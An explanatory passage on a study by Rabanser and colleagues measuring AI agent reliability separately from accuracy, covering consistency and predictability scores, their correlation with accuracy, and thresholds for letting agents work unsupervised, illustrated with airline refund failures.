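Two agents with the same accuracy can fail in different ways. An operator can send the difficult tasks to a person if an agent always fails on the same identifiable ones, but not if it fails at random. One objection to separate measurement is that better models will become reliable anyway. Rabanser and colleagues agree that an agent with perfect accuracy would also be consistent, but point out that current agents are far from perfect.

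Their own leaderboard gives the objection some support. The published scores imply a rank correlation of about 0.88 between accuracy and overall reliability, so the two produce similar rankings. Accuracy has a correlation of about 0.9 with predictability but below 0.6 with consistency.

The definition of the predictability score helps explain this. The score is 1 minus the average squared difference between the agent's confidence and the outcome, where success counts as 1 and failure as 0. An agent that always reports 100% confidence therefore has a predictability score equal to its accuracy. Consistency adds more information because it depends less on how often the agent succeeds.

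Rabanser and colleagues recommend that companies set minimum levels of consistency and safety before letting an agent work unsupervised. They would accept lower reliability where a person reviews the output, as with many coding assistants. In *New Paper*, a blog post about the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that accuracy would have to reach 99.9% to 99.999% before reliability stopped mattering for unsupervised, high-stakes work. For an airline with 100,000 refund requests a year, 99.9% accuracy would still mean 100 failures. If those were all unfinished refunds, a few employees could deal with them, but payments to the wrong people would be much harder to correct.
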